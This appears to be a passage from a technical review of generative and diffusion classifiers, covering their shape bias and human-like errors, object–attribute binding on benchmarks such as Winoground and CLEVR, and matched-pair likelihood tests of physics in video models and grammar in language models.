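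The evidence suggests that the robustness comes from both averaging over noise, which makes the score change slowly, and a good generative model, which keeps the right class's score highest. Weak testing may explain part of the 75.7%, but it cannot explain the certified results, which hold against every attack within their much smaller radii.

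## Do generative classifiers see images more as people do?

An adversarial example shows one difference between networks and people, because it flips the network's label with a change that a person barely notices. Researchers can compare the two more directly by showing people and models the same unusual images and checking how often their answers agree. If generative classifiers agree with people more than other classifiers do, they may have learned what objects look like, and not just which details separate the labels.

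### Two measures of agreement

The shape-texture conflict test has 1,200 images, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog covered in clock faces. There are 16 possible answers. Shape bias counts only the answers that match one of the two objects:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

People have an average shape bias of 96%, and individuals range from 92% to 99%. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among only the shape and texture answers, so a model that gives 95 shape answers, 5 texture answers and 1,100 wrong ones has a shape bias of 95%.

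Error consistency measures whether a model and a person get the same images wrong. Two good classifiers will often agree simply because both are usually right, so the measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If the two have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, and are both right or both wrong on a share $p_{\text{obs}}$ of the images, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad p_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

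Suppose a person and a model are each right 80% of the time. They would agree 68% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 80% gives $\kappa = 0.12/0.32 \approx 0.38$. A model that makes no mistakes scores zero, because it shares no errors with the person. Kappa also doesn't depend on which wrong labels they chose.

### Imagen's record

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, applied both measures to three image generators. They turned Imagen and Stable Diffusion into diffusion classifiers. The third, Parti, is an autoregressive model from Google. The test images came from model-vs-human, a benchmark of 17 sets of sketches, silhouettes and distorted photographs, with 85,120 answers from 90 people. These are some of the results:

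| Model | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on the 17 sets (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99 | 71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93 | 69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92 | 58 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one caption per class | 80 | 55 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 captions per class | 57 | 71 | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B (22 billion parameters) | 87 | 80 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21 | 56 | 0.21 |

Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti all have a shape bias in the human range, which no discriminative model had reached. Only Imagen is clearly ahead of the discriminative models on error consistency. Stable Diffusion is level with ViT-22B, and Parti is below CLIP.

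The two CLIP rows show that a detail as small as the choice of caption can change the comparison. The generative classifiers used a single caption, "A bad photo of a" followed by the class. CLIP's shape bias is 80% with that same caption and 57% when averaged over 80 different captions. Using the same caption for both models is fairer, and it reduces Stable Diffusion's lead over CLIP from 36 points to 13.

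Agreement with people also varied by type of image. All three generators were much worse than people at recognizing rotated objects, and they also had trouble generating them. Imagen did badly on images that keep only fine detail.

Jaini and colleagues also tried four images that are ambiguous or make people see things that aren't there, including the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. With a duck caption, the generators redrew it as a duck facing left, and with a rabbit caption, as a rabbit facing right, which is how people see it. This is suggestive, but the test used four images and did not compare likelihoods. One of the generators was Muse, which stood in for Parti. Jaini and colleagues also tried Muse as a classifier, choosing the caption that gave the redrawn image closest to the original, but it did no better than chance even on undistorted images.

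### Is it the noise?

Jaini and colleagues suspect that the shape bias of diffusion models comes from the noise added to images during training. Noise hides fine texture before it hides outlines, so a network trained on noisy images may come to depend on outlines. In their data, models that did well on blurred images also tended to have a higher shape bias (correlation of 0.59).

To test the idea, they trained a ResNet-50, an ordinary discriminative network, on images with diffusion-style noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they added noise to the test images too. Much of the effect therefore doesn't require a generative objective. Error consistency rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.24, when only the training images had noise. Adding noise to the test images too produced the highest shape bias but the least human pattern of mistakes, with error consistency of 0.18 and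 accuracy of only 43%.

Noise also can't explain Parti's shape bias of 92%, since Parti isn't a diffusion model. Jaini and colleagues say the cause could also be generative training itself, the amount and quality of the data, or the language model that processes the captions. They also tested two image-captioning models and found more shape bias than in most discriminative models, though less than in the three generators. They count the captioning models as generative, although these models learn the probability of a text given an image and don't model the image itself. Their shape bias may come more from learning from language than from modelling images.

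### Blurring an ordinary classifier

A simpler explanation for Imagen may be that its classifier shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture before the network processes the image. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) removed the same detail from the input of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 without retraining it. In one version they shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged them again. In another they applied a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels.

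| | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on the 17 sets (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 72 | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99 | 71 | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP | 60 | 78 | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunken images | 91 | 75 | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 96 | 72 | 0.37 |

The blurred version has higher error consistency than Imagen and halves the remaining gap with people. This blurring, called low-pass filtering, had similar effects on almost all the models that Wolff and colleagues tested. A standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% with blur alone, slightly more than the noise-trained ResNet-50. As blur increases further, shape bias keeps rising but error consistency eventually falls.

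Their explanation is that the people in the experiment were, in effect, looking at blurred images too. Each picture appeared for only 200 milliseconds, and human vision is insensitive to fine detail when an image is shown that briefly. When Wolff and colleagues replaced the Gaussian blur with a filter built from standard measurements of human sensitivity, error consistency was 0.365, almost the same as with the Gaussian blur.

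Some of the gain might come from matching accuracies. Kappa can only be high if the model makes about as many mistakes as people do, and blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to exactly the human average. But extra mistakes on random images would have reduced kappa, so the blur must also have shifted OpenCLIP's mistakes towards the images that people get wrong.

This result makes shape bias weaker evidence of what a network has learned. OpenCLIP's shape bias rose from 60% to 96% without any change to its weights, so the network had already learned enough about shapes to classify by them, but used texture when it was available.

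It is less clear how much of Imagen's behaviour the result explains. Wolff and colleagues conclude that Imagen's low resolution is enough to explain its agreement with people. They show that removing detail can give a discriminative model an equally high error consistency, but Imagen's objective may still contribute. On images shrunk to Imagen's resolution, OpenCLIP's shape bias was still eight points lower than Imagen's. The direct test would be to evaluate an Imagen classifier that works at full resolution.

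### Does this cover Stable Diffusion and Parti?

Shrinking the images can't explain the results for the other two generators. People saw the benchmark's images at 256 by 256 pixels, the same size Parti takes, and Stable Diffusion takes them at 512 by 512. Wolff and colleagues experimented only with discriminative models, so their work doesn't test these cases directly.

Neither model does better than ordinary CLIP on error consistency, so there is little to explain there. Only the generator that shrinks its input has an unusually human pattern of errors.

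Their shape bias remains unexplained. A broader version of the blurring account might explain Stable Diffusion's bias, since the model classifies partly from very noisy images in which fine texture is hard to make out. But its compressed version of the image keeps four numbers for each small patch, so much of the texture can survive compression. Parti has no diffusion noise and no comparable loss of resolution, and its 92% shape bias could come from its objective, its data or its training on captions. These models differ from CLIP in too many ways to identify the cause.

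### Changing only the objective

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, avoid this problem by training the same network with different mixtures of the two objectives. The network is a joint energy-based model, an ordinary classifier with a second interpretation of its outputs.

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. Write $f_y(x)$ for the logit of class $y$. The joint energy-based model treats $-f_y(x)$ as the energy of the pair $(x, y)$, where low energy means that the image and the label are probable together:

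$$p(x, y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities of all possible pairs add up to one. Both parts of the joint distribution follow from this:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f_{y'}(x)}}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_{y} e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}$$

Classifiers already use the first formula. The second also uses the overall level of the logits, which classifiers normally ignore. If one image has logits 2 and 0 and another has 12 and 10, the posterior for the first class is 88% in both cases, because it depends only on the difference between the logits. But the second image's density is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as high. Discriminative training leaves the overall level of the logits unconstrained, while generative training makes it reflect the image's density.

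Nobody can compute $Z$, because it involves an integral over every possible image. Training avoids computing it by generating images from the model, starting from an earlier sample and moving it 20 small, noisy steps towards lower energy. It then lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of the generated ones.

The full objective is a weighted sum:

$$\alpha\, c \log p(x) + (1-\alpha) \log p(y \mid x)$$

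Here $c$ rescales the generative term so that both terms have a similar influence on the network. With $\alpha = 0$ the training is purely discriminative, and with $\alpha = 1$ it uses only $p(x)$. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained models at eleven values of $\alpha$ and compared them with people on six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What people did | Best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual similarity | Judged which distorted patch looks more like the original, and whether a distortion is visible | 0.6 |
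| Gloss | Rated how glossy rendered surfaces look | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty | Labelled CIFAR-10 images, about 51 people per image | 0.8 |
| Distorted images | Classified the 17 sets from model-vs-human | 0.5–0.6 |
| Shape-texture conflict | Classified images with conflicting cues | 0.5–0.6 |
| Diagnostic regions | Clicked on the parts of a picture that identify the object | 0.3 |

Neither the purely generative nor the purely discriminative model matched people best in any test. The gloss result revises an earlier finding that a generative model predicted people's ratings better than a discriminative ResNet. When the architecture was the same, the purely discriminative version predicted the ratings better than the purely generative one, and the even mixture did better than both models from the earlier study.

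The peak in the middle is less surprising given that the model at $\alpha = 1$ never learns from labels. Its classification outputs are still random, so it was bound to do badly wherever people had to name objects. It also differs from an ordinary generative classifier, which is trained on $p(x \mid y)$. By Bayes' rule, that training rewards both $\log p(x)$ and $\log p(y \mid x)$, so an ordinary generative classifier lies somewhere between the two extremes, though the rescaling by $c$ makes it hard to say where. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding $p(x)$ to discriminative training makes a network more like people, but it doesn't show that ordinary generative classifiers are too generative.

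Shape bias rose steadily with $\alpha$, to nearly 70% in the best mixed models, so it didn't peak in the middle either. Middle values of $\alpha$ come out best on that benchmark because Chang Ortega and colleagues measure how far models are from people in accuracy as well as shape bias. The steady rise may be the most useful result here, since every version received the same input and blurring can't explain it. A generative objective might still teach a network to discount fine detail without blurred input. When Chang Ortega and colleagues moved test images towards lower energy, fine texture faded and shape bias rose further in models with $\alpha$ of 0.3 or more.

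These networks are small by current standards, and their error consistency stays below that of Imagen and Stable Diffusion. The size of the effect in a large image generator is unknown.

### Images that make models disagree

On ordinary test images most good classifiers give the same answers, so agreement with people can't separate them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, instead created images on which two models disagree. To find an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3, they started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step to increase

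$$\min\left\{p_A(7 \mid x),\; p_B(3 \mid x)\right\}$$

The version they used also requires each model to reject the other's digit. Whatever a person answers, at least one of the models must be wrong. Neuroscientists have since developed the approach further, and the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announces a review of that work.

In the first experiment, 30 people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 such images and 100 ordinary MNIST digits, and nine models were tested on how well they predicted the ratings. When both models in a pair were ordinary discriminative networks, the image usually looked meaningless to people, although both networks classified it as a digit with high confidence. When one model was generative, people almost always recognized the digit that the generative model had assigned to the image. ABS, the analysis-by-synthesis classifier with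 one autoencoder per digit, predicted people's ratings best.

Golan and colleagues checked whether ABS did best only because it has a separate network for each digit. Ten separate discriminative networks did no better than one. On the ordinary digits alone, however, discriminative models predicted people's answers better than ABS did.

The second experiment used CIFAR-10 and 60 people. ABS doesn't work well on photographs, so a joint energy-based model took its place, and it too predicted people's answers best overall. In a nearly controlled comparison, Golan and colleagues trained the same architecture with the same code but set the weight of the generative term to zero, and this network predicted the answers much less well. The energy-based model's one other advantage was that it adjusted each test image in 20 steps towards higher likelihood before classifying it.

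On the controversial images alone, the energy-based model did not predict people's answers significantly better than two discriminative networks with adversarial training. Adversarial training and a generative objective both make a network harder to fool, and that may be why its answers are closer to people's on such strange images. No model in either experiment predicted a person's answers as well as the average of the other people did.

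Both comparisons that hold the architecture fixed show that a generative objective can make a classifier's answers more like people's. Adversarial training and simple blurring also do this well. Imagen's record error consistency, the best-known result here, is weak evidence for the objective because a blurred discriminative model surpasses it.

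## Do diffusion classifiers know which property belongs to which object?

A classifier can name everything in a picture and still be wrong about how those things are related. "There is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug" use the same words to describe different scenes. Binding is the task of matching each property or role to the right object.

CLIP is bad at binding properties to objects. It turns the picture into one list of numbers and the caption into another, then measures how similar the lists are. Its contrastive training rewards it for picking the right caption from a batch of mostly unrelated ones. If only one caption in the batch mentions both a mug and grass, CLIP can identify it from those words without using their order. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) argues that contrastive training therefore gives a model little reason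 to learn word order, and that treating a caption as an unordered bag of words is a good strategy.

Diffusion training seems more likely to teach a model binding, because a model that predicts grass inside the mug should be worse at denoising an image of a mug on a lawn.

### Winoground

Winoground is a set of 400 examples, each with two pictures $I_0, I_1$ and two captions $C_0, C_1$ that contain the same words in a different order. With $s$ for the model's score, an example counts as correct only if

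$$s(C_0, I_0) > s(C_1, I_0) \quad \text{and} \quad s(C_1, I_1) > s(C_0, I_1)$$

The text score is the share of examples a model gets right. Random guessing gets both comparisons in an example right 25% of the time. A model that favours the same caption for both pictures scores zero, so scores can fall well below chance. Each comparison holds the picture fixed, so $\log p(x)$ cancels, as in ordinary classification.

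In 2023 Li and colleagues reported these text scores, in percent, for their Stable Diffusion classifier:

| What the captions swap | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 46.1 | 39.0 | 27.0 |
| Relations | 29.2 | 26.6 | 25.8 |
| Both | 80.8 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| All examples | 38.5 | 33.0 | 28.2 |

People score 89.5%. The diffusion classifier got 22 more examples right than OpenCLIP. On the 233 examples that swap a relation, such as who sits and who stands, it got 68 right. Guessing would get about 58 right on average, and at least 68 roughly 8% of the time.

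Stable Diffusion 2.0 uses OpenCLIP's text encoder, so Li and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from connecting words to the picture. That gain may be due to the network's architecture rather than generative training. Clark and Jaini point out that a diffusion network can use the caption while it processes the image, whereas CLIP processes the two separately.

### Spheres and cubes

Clark and Jaini ran a more controlled test on computer-drawn scenes of two objects, such as a yellow sphere and a grey cube. Each task has 1,000 examples and two captions to choose from, so chance is 50%. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

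| What the captions describe | Imagen | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colour, present or absent | 96 | 85 | 94 |
| Shape and colour of both objects | 100 | 85 | 54 |
| Shape and size of both objects | 99 | 63 | 52 |
| Shape and position of both objects | 74 | 49 | 50 |
| Colour of one object, given its shape | 73 | 59 | 53 |

CLIP recognizes the colours in an image but can't match them to the right objects. Imagen can, though part of its advantage may come from a stronger text encoder.

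Imagen's 73% in the last row is odd. When an image shows a yellow sphere and a gray cube, Imagen always scores "a yellow sphere and a gray cube" above the caption with the colours swapped, yet it often scores "a gray sphere" above "a yellow sphere". In many of these mistakes, the higher-scoring caption names the colour of the larger object. Clark and Jaini suspect that under heavy noise, naming the colour of a large region helps with denoising even if the caption attaches that colour to the wrong shape. If so, Imagen has learned which colour belongs to which shape, but the score partly hides this.

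### Large regions dominate the score

The denoising error is an average over the whole picture. In an invented example, a wrong word raises the error by 0.05 in the 2% of the picture that shows a spoon, but happens to lower it by 0.003 in the 40% that shows a table. The average error falls by 0.0002, so the classifier picks the wrong caption.

In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 2 as a classifier on scenes with one large object. It rejected the wrong caption 95% of the time when the caption changed the large object, but only 59% of the time when it changed a small one. OpenCLIP's rate fell less, from nearly 100% to 77%. Replacing backgrounds with clashing textures lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 19 percentage points and OpenCLIP's by 7.

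They also tested colour binding on pairs of fruit, with captions like "a red strawberry and another object". If the strawberry is next to a banana, a model might choose "yellow strawberry" because there is yellow in the picture. The diffusion classifier chose the other fruit's colour 64% of the time, and OpenCLIP did so 87% of the time. When the fruit had unnatural colours, both models chose correctly about 62% of the time. Many of the original mistakes therefore depend on the usual colours of fruit.

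In Fathi and colleagues' results for materials, the diffusion classifier was right 8% of the time and OpenCLIP 26%. This doesn't quite support their claim that the diffusion classifier matches properties to objects more accurately in every category they tried.

### Thirty-three tasks

Jeong and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in 2025, with three versions of Stable Diffusion, five CLIP models and 33 tasks from ten benchmarks. The diffusion classifiers averaged the error over 30 noise levels with equal weights. A selection of the results, in percent:

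| Task | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 3 medium | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 32 | 36 | 34 | 34 |
| CLEVR: recognize a colour | 84 | 85 | 63 | 98 |
| CLEVR: bind two colours | 63 | 81 | 57 | 52 |
| VisMin: objects | 79 | 80 | 46 | 91 |
| VisMin: spatial relations | 19 | 13 | 44 | 9 |
| VisMin: counting | 36 | 39 | 26 | 65 |
| SPEC: counting | 20 | 23 | 18 | 42 |

CLEVR contains computer-drawn scenes of the kind Clark and Jaini used. VisMin contains pairs of pictures that differ in one detail, and it uses the same scoring as Winoground. OpenCLIP's 9% on spatial relations is therefore far below chance, which suggests that it usually scores the same caption higher for both pictures.

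The lead on Winoground has shrunk to two points. Stable Diffusion 2.0 still binds colours far better than OpenCLIP, even though it is worse at recognizing them. Averaged over all tasks of each kind, diffusion classifiers did best on spatial position, roughly matched CLIP on the harder attribute tasks, and fell behind on recognizing objects and above all on counting. (These averages give every task equal weight, including some whose scores move in steps of a fifteenth or a twentieth, which implies only 15 or 20 items.)

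Generative training hasn't removed the bag-of-words problem either. In one task, models had to pick a photograph's original caption over scrambled versions of it. OpenCLIP chose correctly 40% of the time, Stable Diffusion 2.0 34% and Stable Diffusion 3 18%.

### Recognizing their own pictures

Stable Diffusion 3 generates complex scenes better than its predecessors, so its poor results need explaining. Jeong and colleagues built a benchmark, Self-Bench, from pictures the diffusion models had generated. Each model generated four pictures for every prompt, such as "a parking meter left of a teddy bear". Three people checked the pictures, and only those all three approved went into the main test set. The classifier had to pick the original prompt over alternatives, such as the same two objects with "right of", "above" or "below".

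Accuracies on the approved pictures, in percent:

| Task | SD 3 on its own pictures | OpenCLIP on the same pictures | SD 3 on SD 2.0's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 98 | 97 | 63 |
| Colours of two objects | 95 | 49 | 53 |
| Position | 89 | 33 | 42 |
| Counting (one to four) | 91 | 97 | 57 |

Stable Diffusion 3 matches colours and positions to the right objects very well on pictures it generated, while OpenCLIP does badly on them. Stable Diffusion 3 loses most of that ability on pictures from an older version of Stable Diffusion. The last column has little data for two tasks, because Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced only 36 approved pictures for colours and 19 for position.

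A model could also score highly on its own pictures by recovering the prompt regardless of what the picture shows. Jeong and colleagues argue against this, because accuracy was higher on approved pictures than on the full set. But their figures imply that Stable Diffusion 3 still picked the prompt for about 70% of the counting pictures that people had rejected. OpenCLIP, which didn't generate the pictures, did so for about half. The prompt wasn't always wrong, since some rejected pictures were merely ambiguous, but the difference suggests that Stable Diffusion 3 sometimes makes the same mistake when classifying a picture as it made when drawing it. *Unison* (2026), a benchmark for models that draw and also answer questions, calls this spurious consistency, as when a model miscounts five people as six and then draws six.

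### Why can a model draw a scene but not recognize it?

When a generative model draws, it only has to produce a picture that fits the caption, but when it classifies, it has to score any picture it is given, including pictures in a style it would never produce. Stable Diffusion also usually draws with guidance, which exaggerates the caption's effect at each denoising step, and Jeong and colleagues classified without guidance.

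A model may fail to recognize a scene because it lacks the concept, because the image is outside the range it models well, or because averaging the denoising errors over noise levels hides the answer they contain.

If a model lacked a concept, it should fail on its own pictures too. Stable Diffusion 3 doesn't, at least for colours, positions and numbers up to four. Unfamiliar pictures might be a problem because its training has left it tending to draw glossy, well-centred objects, unlike those in many test images. Jeong and colleagues tried to close this gap by learning a made-up word for the style of each test set and adding it to the captions. Accuracy fell from 59% to 57% on CLEVR colour binding and rose from 27% to 29% on a test of spatial relations. So either style is not the main problem or a single word can't fix it.

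Tuning the weights on the noise levels with a few labelled examples helped much more. It raised Stable Diffusion 3's score on CLEVR colour binding from 63% to 98%, so the denoising errors did contain the information needed for this task. Its score on the spatial test rose from 30% to 42%, and its counting score on SPEC rose by only 5 points. The two older models gained little overall.

Jeong and colleagues also report that weighting the noise levels can raise Stable Diffusion 3's accuracy on position from 33% to 95% for pictures made by other models. The 95% figure means little, because they fitted 100 weights, one for each noise level, to the same 25 pictures they tested on.

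Poor weighting and unfamiliar pictures may be related. Stable Diffusion 3 gained more from new weights on test sets that looked less like its own pictures, though this pattern comes from only seven test sets. Counting remains the hardest failure to explain. The model can count objects in its own pictures but not in real ones, and new weights barely help. It may have learned to count only in the tidy scenes it generates.

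The weights were chosen using labels, so the 98% result shows only that the errors contain information about which property belongs to which object. The likelihood itself may still rank the captions wrongly.

### Models that draw and answer questions

Many newer systems, called unified multimodal models, generate pictures and answer questions about them in text. Their answers are discriminative because the model predicts text from the picture. These answers show whether learning to generate something helps a model recognize it, and the evidence so far mostly suggests that it doesn't. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) tested over 30 models and found that unified models generally do worse on standard picture-understanding tasks than the question-answering models they are based on.

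Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, wrote 646 questions that a model can answer in words or with a picture. In one, the model sees three ducks and two birds and has to swap the numbers. On questions of world knowledge, the open model Bagel was right 88.2% of the time in words and 58.5% in pictures. It was right in both on 52.2% of the questions, close to the 51.6% (0.882 × 0.585) expected if the two abilities were unrelated. Whether Bagel can answer a question in words therefore barely predicts whether it can draw the answer.

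They also trained three models on false or unfamiliar claims, for example that a microwave oven is a rice cooker. Training a model to answer questions according to these claims barely changed what it drew, and training it to draw according to them barely changed its answers. The experiment used only about 100 claims, but it suggests that answering questions and drawing rely on largely separate knowledge even within one model.

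Here the usual gap is the reverse of Stable Diffusion 3's. *UniCorn* (2026) describes models that recognize content they can't draw. *GIR-Bench* (2025) attributes this partly to design, since many of these systems connect a strong language model to a separate image generator through a narrow link. A diffusion classifier has no such divide, because it uses the same network and the same denoising errors for both recognition and generation.

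*UniEval* (2025) found that most unified models understood their own pictures better than an outside model did, although shared mistakes of the kind *Unison* describes could inflate such results.

There is also some evidence that the drawing side holds details that the answering side lacks. *What Generation Knows* (Ru, Lian and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each side's internal description responded to a change in one object, property, relation or number, using 2,084 pairs of pictures. The control altered the same region by the same amount without making the meaningful change. Relative to this control, the drawing side responded more strongly than the answering side in all six models and for all four kinds of change, with the smallest advantage for number. Passing the drawing side's description to the answering side raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 to 6.0 points over ordinary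 training on the same data.

Many of these models use one network to encode images for generation and another, related to CLIP, to encode them for answering questions. The network used for generation is built to preserve fine detail, so a stronger response may only show that the detail survives in the part of the model that generates images. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the information is useful, but the model needed extra training before it could use it.

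## Can matched pairs show whether a model has learned a rule?

The binding tests held the picture fixed and changed the caption, so the picture's own likelihood cancelled. But changing the caption can't test for learned rules that aren't labels. For example, a video generator may have learned that a dropped ball never bounces higher than its starting point, and a language model may have learned that "every child" takes a singular verb. To test for such a rule, researchers build a matched pair of inputs that differ only in whether they obey the rule, and check which one the model assigns a higher probability.

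Call the obedient input $x^+$ and the other $x^-$. Loosely, the difference in their log-likelihoods has two parts:

$$\log p(x^+) - \log p(x^-) = r + s$$

Here $r$ is the effect of obeying the rule and $s$ is the effect of every other difference between the inputs. The test assumes that $s$ is too small to change the sign. Bayes' rule guarantees that the irrelevant part cancels in classification, but in a matched pair it cancels only if the people who built the pair were careful enough. The log-likelihood of a video can run to many thousands of nats, so an accidental change in texture might raise it by 200 nats while breaking a law of physics lowers it by only 50. The impossible video would then have the higher likelihood.

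### Possible and impossible videos

Psychologists study infants in a similar way by showing them an impossible event and timing how long they look. *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to twelve video diffusion models. It uses Blender, a 3D graphics program, to simulate twelve simple scenarios. Five involve solid objects, such as colliding balls or a pendulum, three involve fluids, two involve cloth and two involve shadows. Each scenario has ten variations with different objects, textures or surroundings. Within a variation, the possible and impossible versions have the same camera, lighting and materials, but each impossible version breaks one physical law. For example, a ball may pass through the floor, or a shadow may appear on the ceiling.

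The scoring follows the diffusion classifier, except that it compares two videos with the same caption rather than one input with different captions. Both videos in a pair get the same noise, at ten evenly spaced noise levels. The model makes a mistake when the valid video's average denoising error, $\mathcal{L}(x)$, is at least as high as the impossible one's.

The plausibility preference error, or PPE, is the share of pairs that a model gets wrong:

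$$\text{PPE} = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_R}{R}, \qquad e_r = \frac{\text{pairs in variation } r \text{ with } \mathcal{L}(x^+) \geq \mathcal{L}(x^-)}{\text{all pairs in variation } r}$$

$R$ is the number of variations, and every valid video in a variation is paired with every impossible one. Guessing gives 50%. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | All 12 scenarios | Cloth waving | Cube hits pile of spheres | Pendulum | Orbiting shadow |
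|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 60.8 | 78.6 | 61.1 | 51.7 | 71.7 |
| ModelScope | 52.9 | 84.3 | 78.9 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Mochi | 51.9 | 82.9 | 84.4 | 65.0 | 58.3 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 49.8 | 81.4 | 83.3 | 65.0 | 23.3 |
| LTX | 44.7 | 48.6 | 18.9 | 68.3 | 75.0 |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 43.8 | 22.9 | 25.6 | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| Wan2.1 (14B) | 43.8 | 34.3 | 43.3 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Hunyuan | 43.6 | 77.1 | 50.0 | 21.7 | 38.3 |

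The average over all twelve models is 49.7%, almost exactly what guessing would give, but individual scores are often far above or below 50%. Larger models generally did better, and most models did better with more frames. Yuan and colleagues describe fluids as the hardest domain, but in their own scores the two cloth scenarios average 56% and the three fluid scenarios 48%.

The denoising error is only a proxy for the likelihood, and it is a looser one here because the models predicted the noise with guidance and with a second prompt listing faults to avoid, such as blur and jitter. However, changing the strength of the guidance or rewording the captions made little difference.

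### Does the error measure an understanding of physics?

Yuan and colleagues checked their scores against human judgement. Each model generated 120 videos of the same scenarios, and people rated the physics in them from 1 to 5. Kendall's tau between the human and PPE rankings of the models was 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This means that about 72% of pairs of models come in the same order in both rankings. Three automatic judges, which scored the generated videos directly, had taus of 0.39, 0.33 and −0.09. The PPE result is encouraging but weak evidence, because with only twelve models a random ranking would give a tau at least as far from zero as 0.44 about one time in twenty. For waving cloth alone, PPE's tau was 0.0.

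They also found almost no correlation between PPE and the visual quality of the videos a model generates, so a model doesn't score well on PPE simply because it makes better-looking videos. But the lack of correlation doesn't show that the valid and impossible test videos are equally easy to denoise.

Results on a second benchmark, IntPhys, give more reason for doubt. Its matched pairs test the principles that objects persist, keep their shape and move continuously. Hunyuan was best there too, with an error of 30.5%. The other eight models tested had errors between 43.6% and 51.1%, and they ranked very differently than on the main test. AnimateDiff, the worst of all on the main test, came third of nine, and Wan2.1, one of the best, came second to last. If both benchmarks measured a general grasp of physics, their rankings should agree more closely.

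### Could the models just favour simpler videos?

Six of the twelve models got more than 80% of the cloth-waving pairs wrong. A model that had learned nothing about cloth should get about half of them wrong, provided the pairs are well matched. ModelScope got 84% wrong, so it detects a difference between the two kinds of video but usually gives the impossible one the lower denoising error. Either it has learned false physics or, more plausibly, $s$ is not small.

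Yuan and colleagues suggest that an impossible event may be visually easier to model than a real one. Generative models tend to give smoother, more compressible inputs higher density, but *LikePhys* doesn't test whether this tendency explains the errors.

Some of the violations do make a video simpler. In one version of the cloth scenario, parts of the cloth suddenly freeze, which leaves less motion to predict. But in others the cloth shatters, explodes or jumps from one position to another, and these should be harder to predict than ordinary waving. A model that gets more than 80% of the pairs wrong must be failing on several kinds of violation, so freezing alone can't explain the result. (An exploding cloth might leave an empty background behind, which would be simple again.)

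The most informative violation, which appears in all twelve scenarios, scrambles the order of the frames. Scrambling leaves the individual images unchanged but makes the motion less smooth, so a preference for simple videos should favour the valid version. Yet Yuan and colleagues report relatively high errors for this violation, and more variation between models than for any other. A preference for simple videos may explain part of the overall error, but some models seem to make little use of the order of events.

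### Pairs of sentences

Matched pairs are older and more common in language research, where they are called minimal pairs. Autoregressive language models are also easier to test than diffusion models because they give the exact probability of a sentence. The best-known collection is BLiMP, which *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) describes as 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs that a program generated from linguists' templates. People agree with its labels 96.4% of the time.

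The obvious objection is that probability and grammaticality are different things. Noam Chomsky's famous sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but it was very improbable when Chomsky made it up. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why pairs can still work. In their model, a writer starts with a message $m$ and usually expresses it grammatically, but makes a mistake with a small probability $\epsilon$. Suppose there are $K$ possible mistakes, all equally likely. A grammatical sentence then has a probability of about $P(m)(1-\epsilon)$, and a version with one mistake about $P(m)(1-\epsilon)\,\epsilon/K$. For a grammatical sentence $s^+$ with message $m$, and a sentence $s^-$ that is one mistake away from expressing $m'$, this implies

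$$\log\frac{P(s^+)}{P(s^-)} \approx \log\frac{P(m)}{P(m')} + \log\frac{K}{\epsilon}$$

If both sentences express the same message, the first term is zero and the grammatical sentence is more probable. If the messages differ, the first term can outweigh the second. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $K = 100$, a grammatical sentence is 10,000 times as probable as an ungrammatical one with the same message, so the ungrammatical sentence is more probable whenever its message is more than 10,000 times as common as the grammatical sentence's message.

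The problem shows up even in very short sentences. GPT-2, an early language model, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". The first looks like a typo for "The moon emerges", and people write about one moon far more often than about several. Two sentences can therefore differ by only one letter and still be poorly matched.

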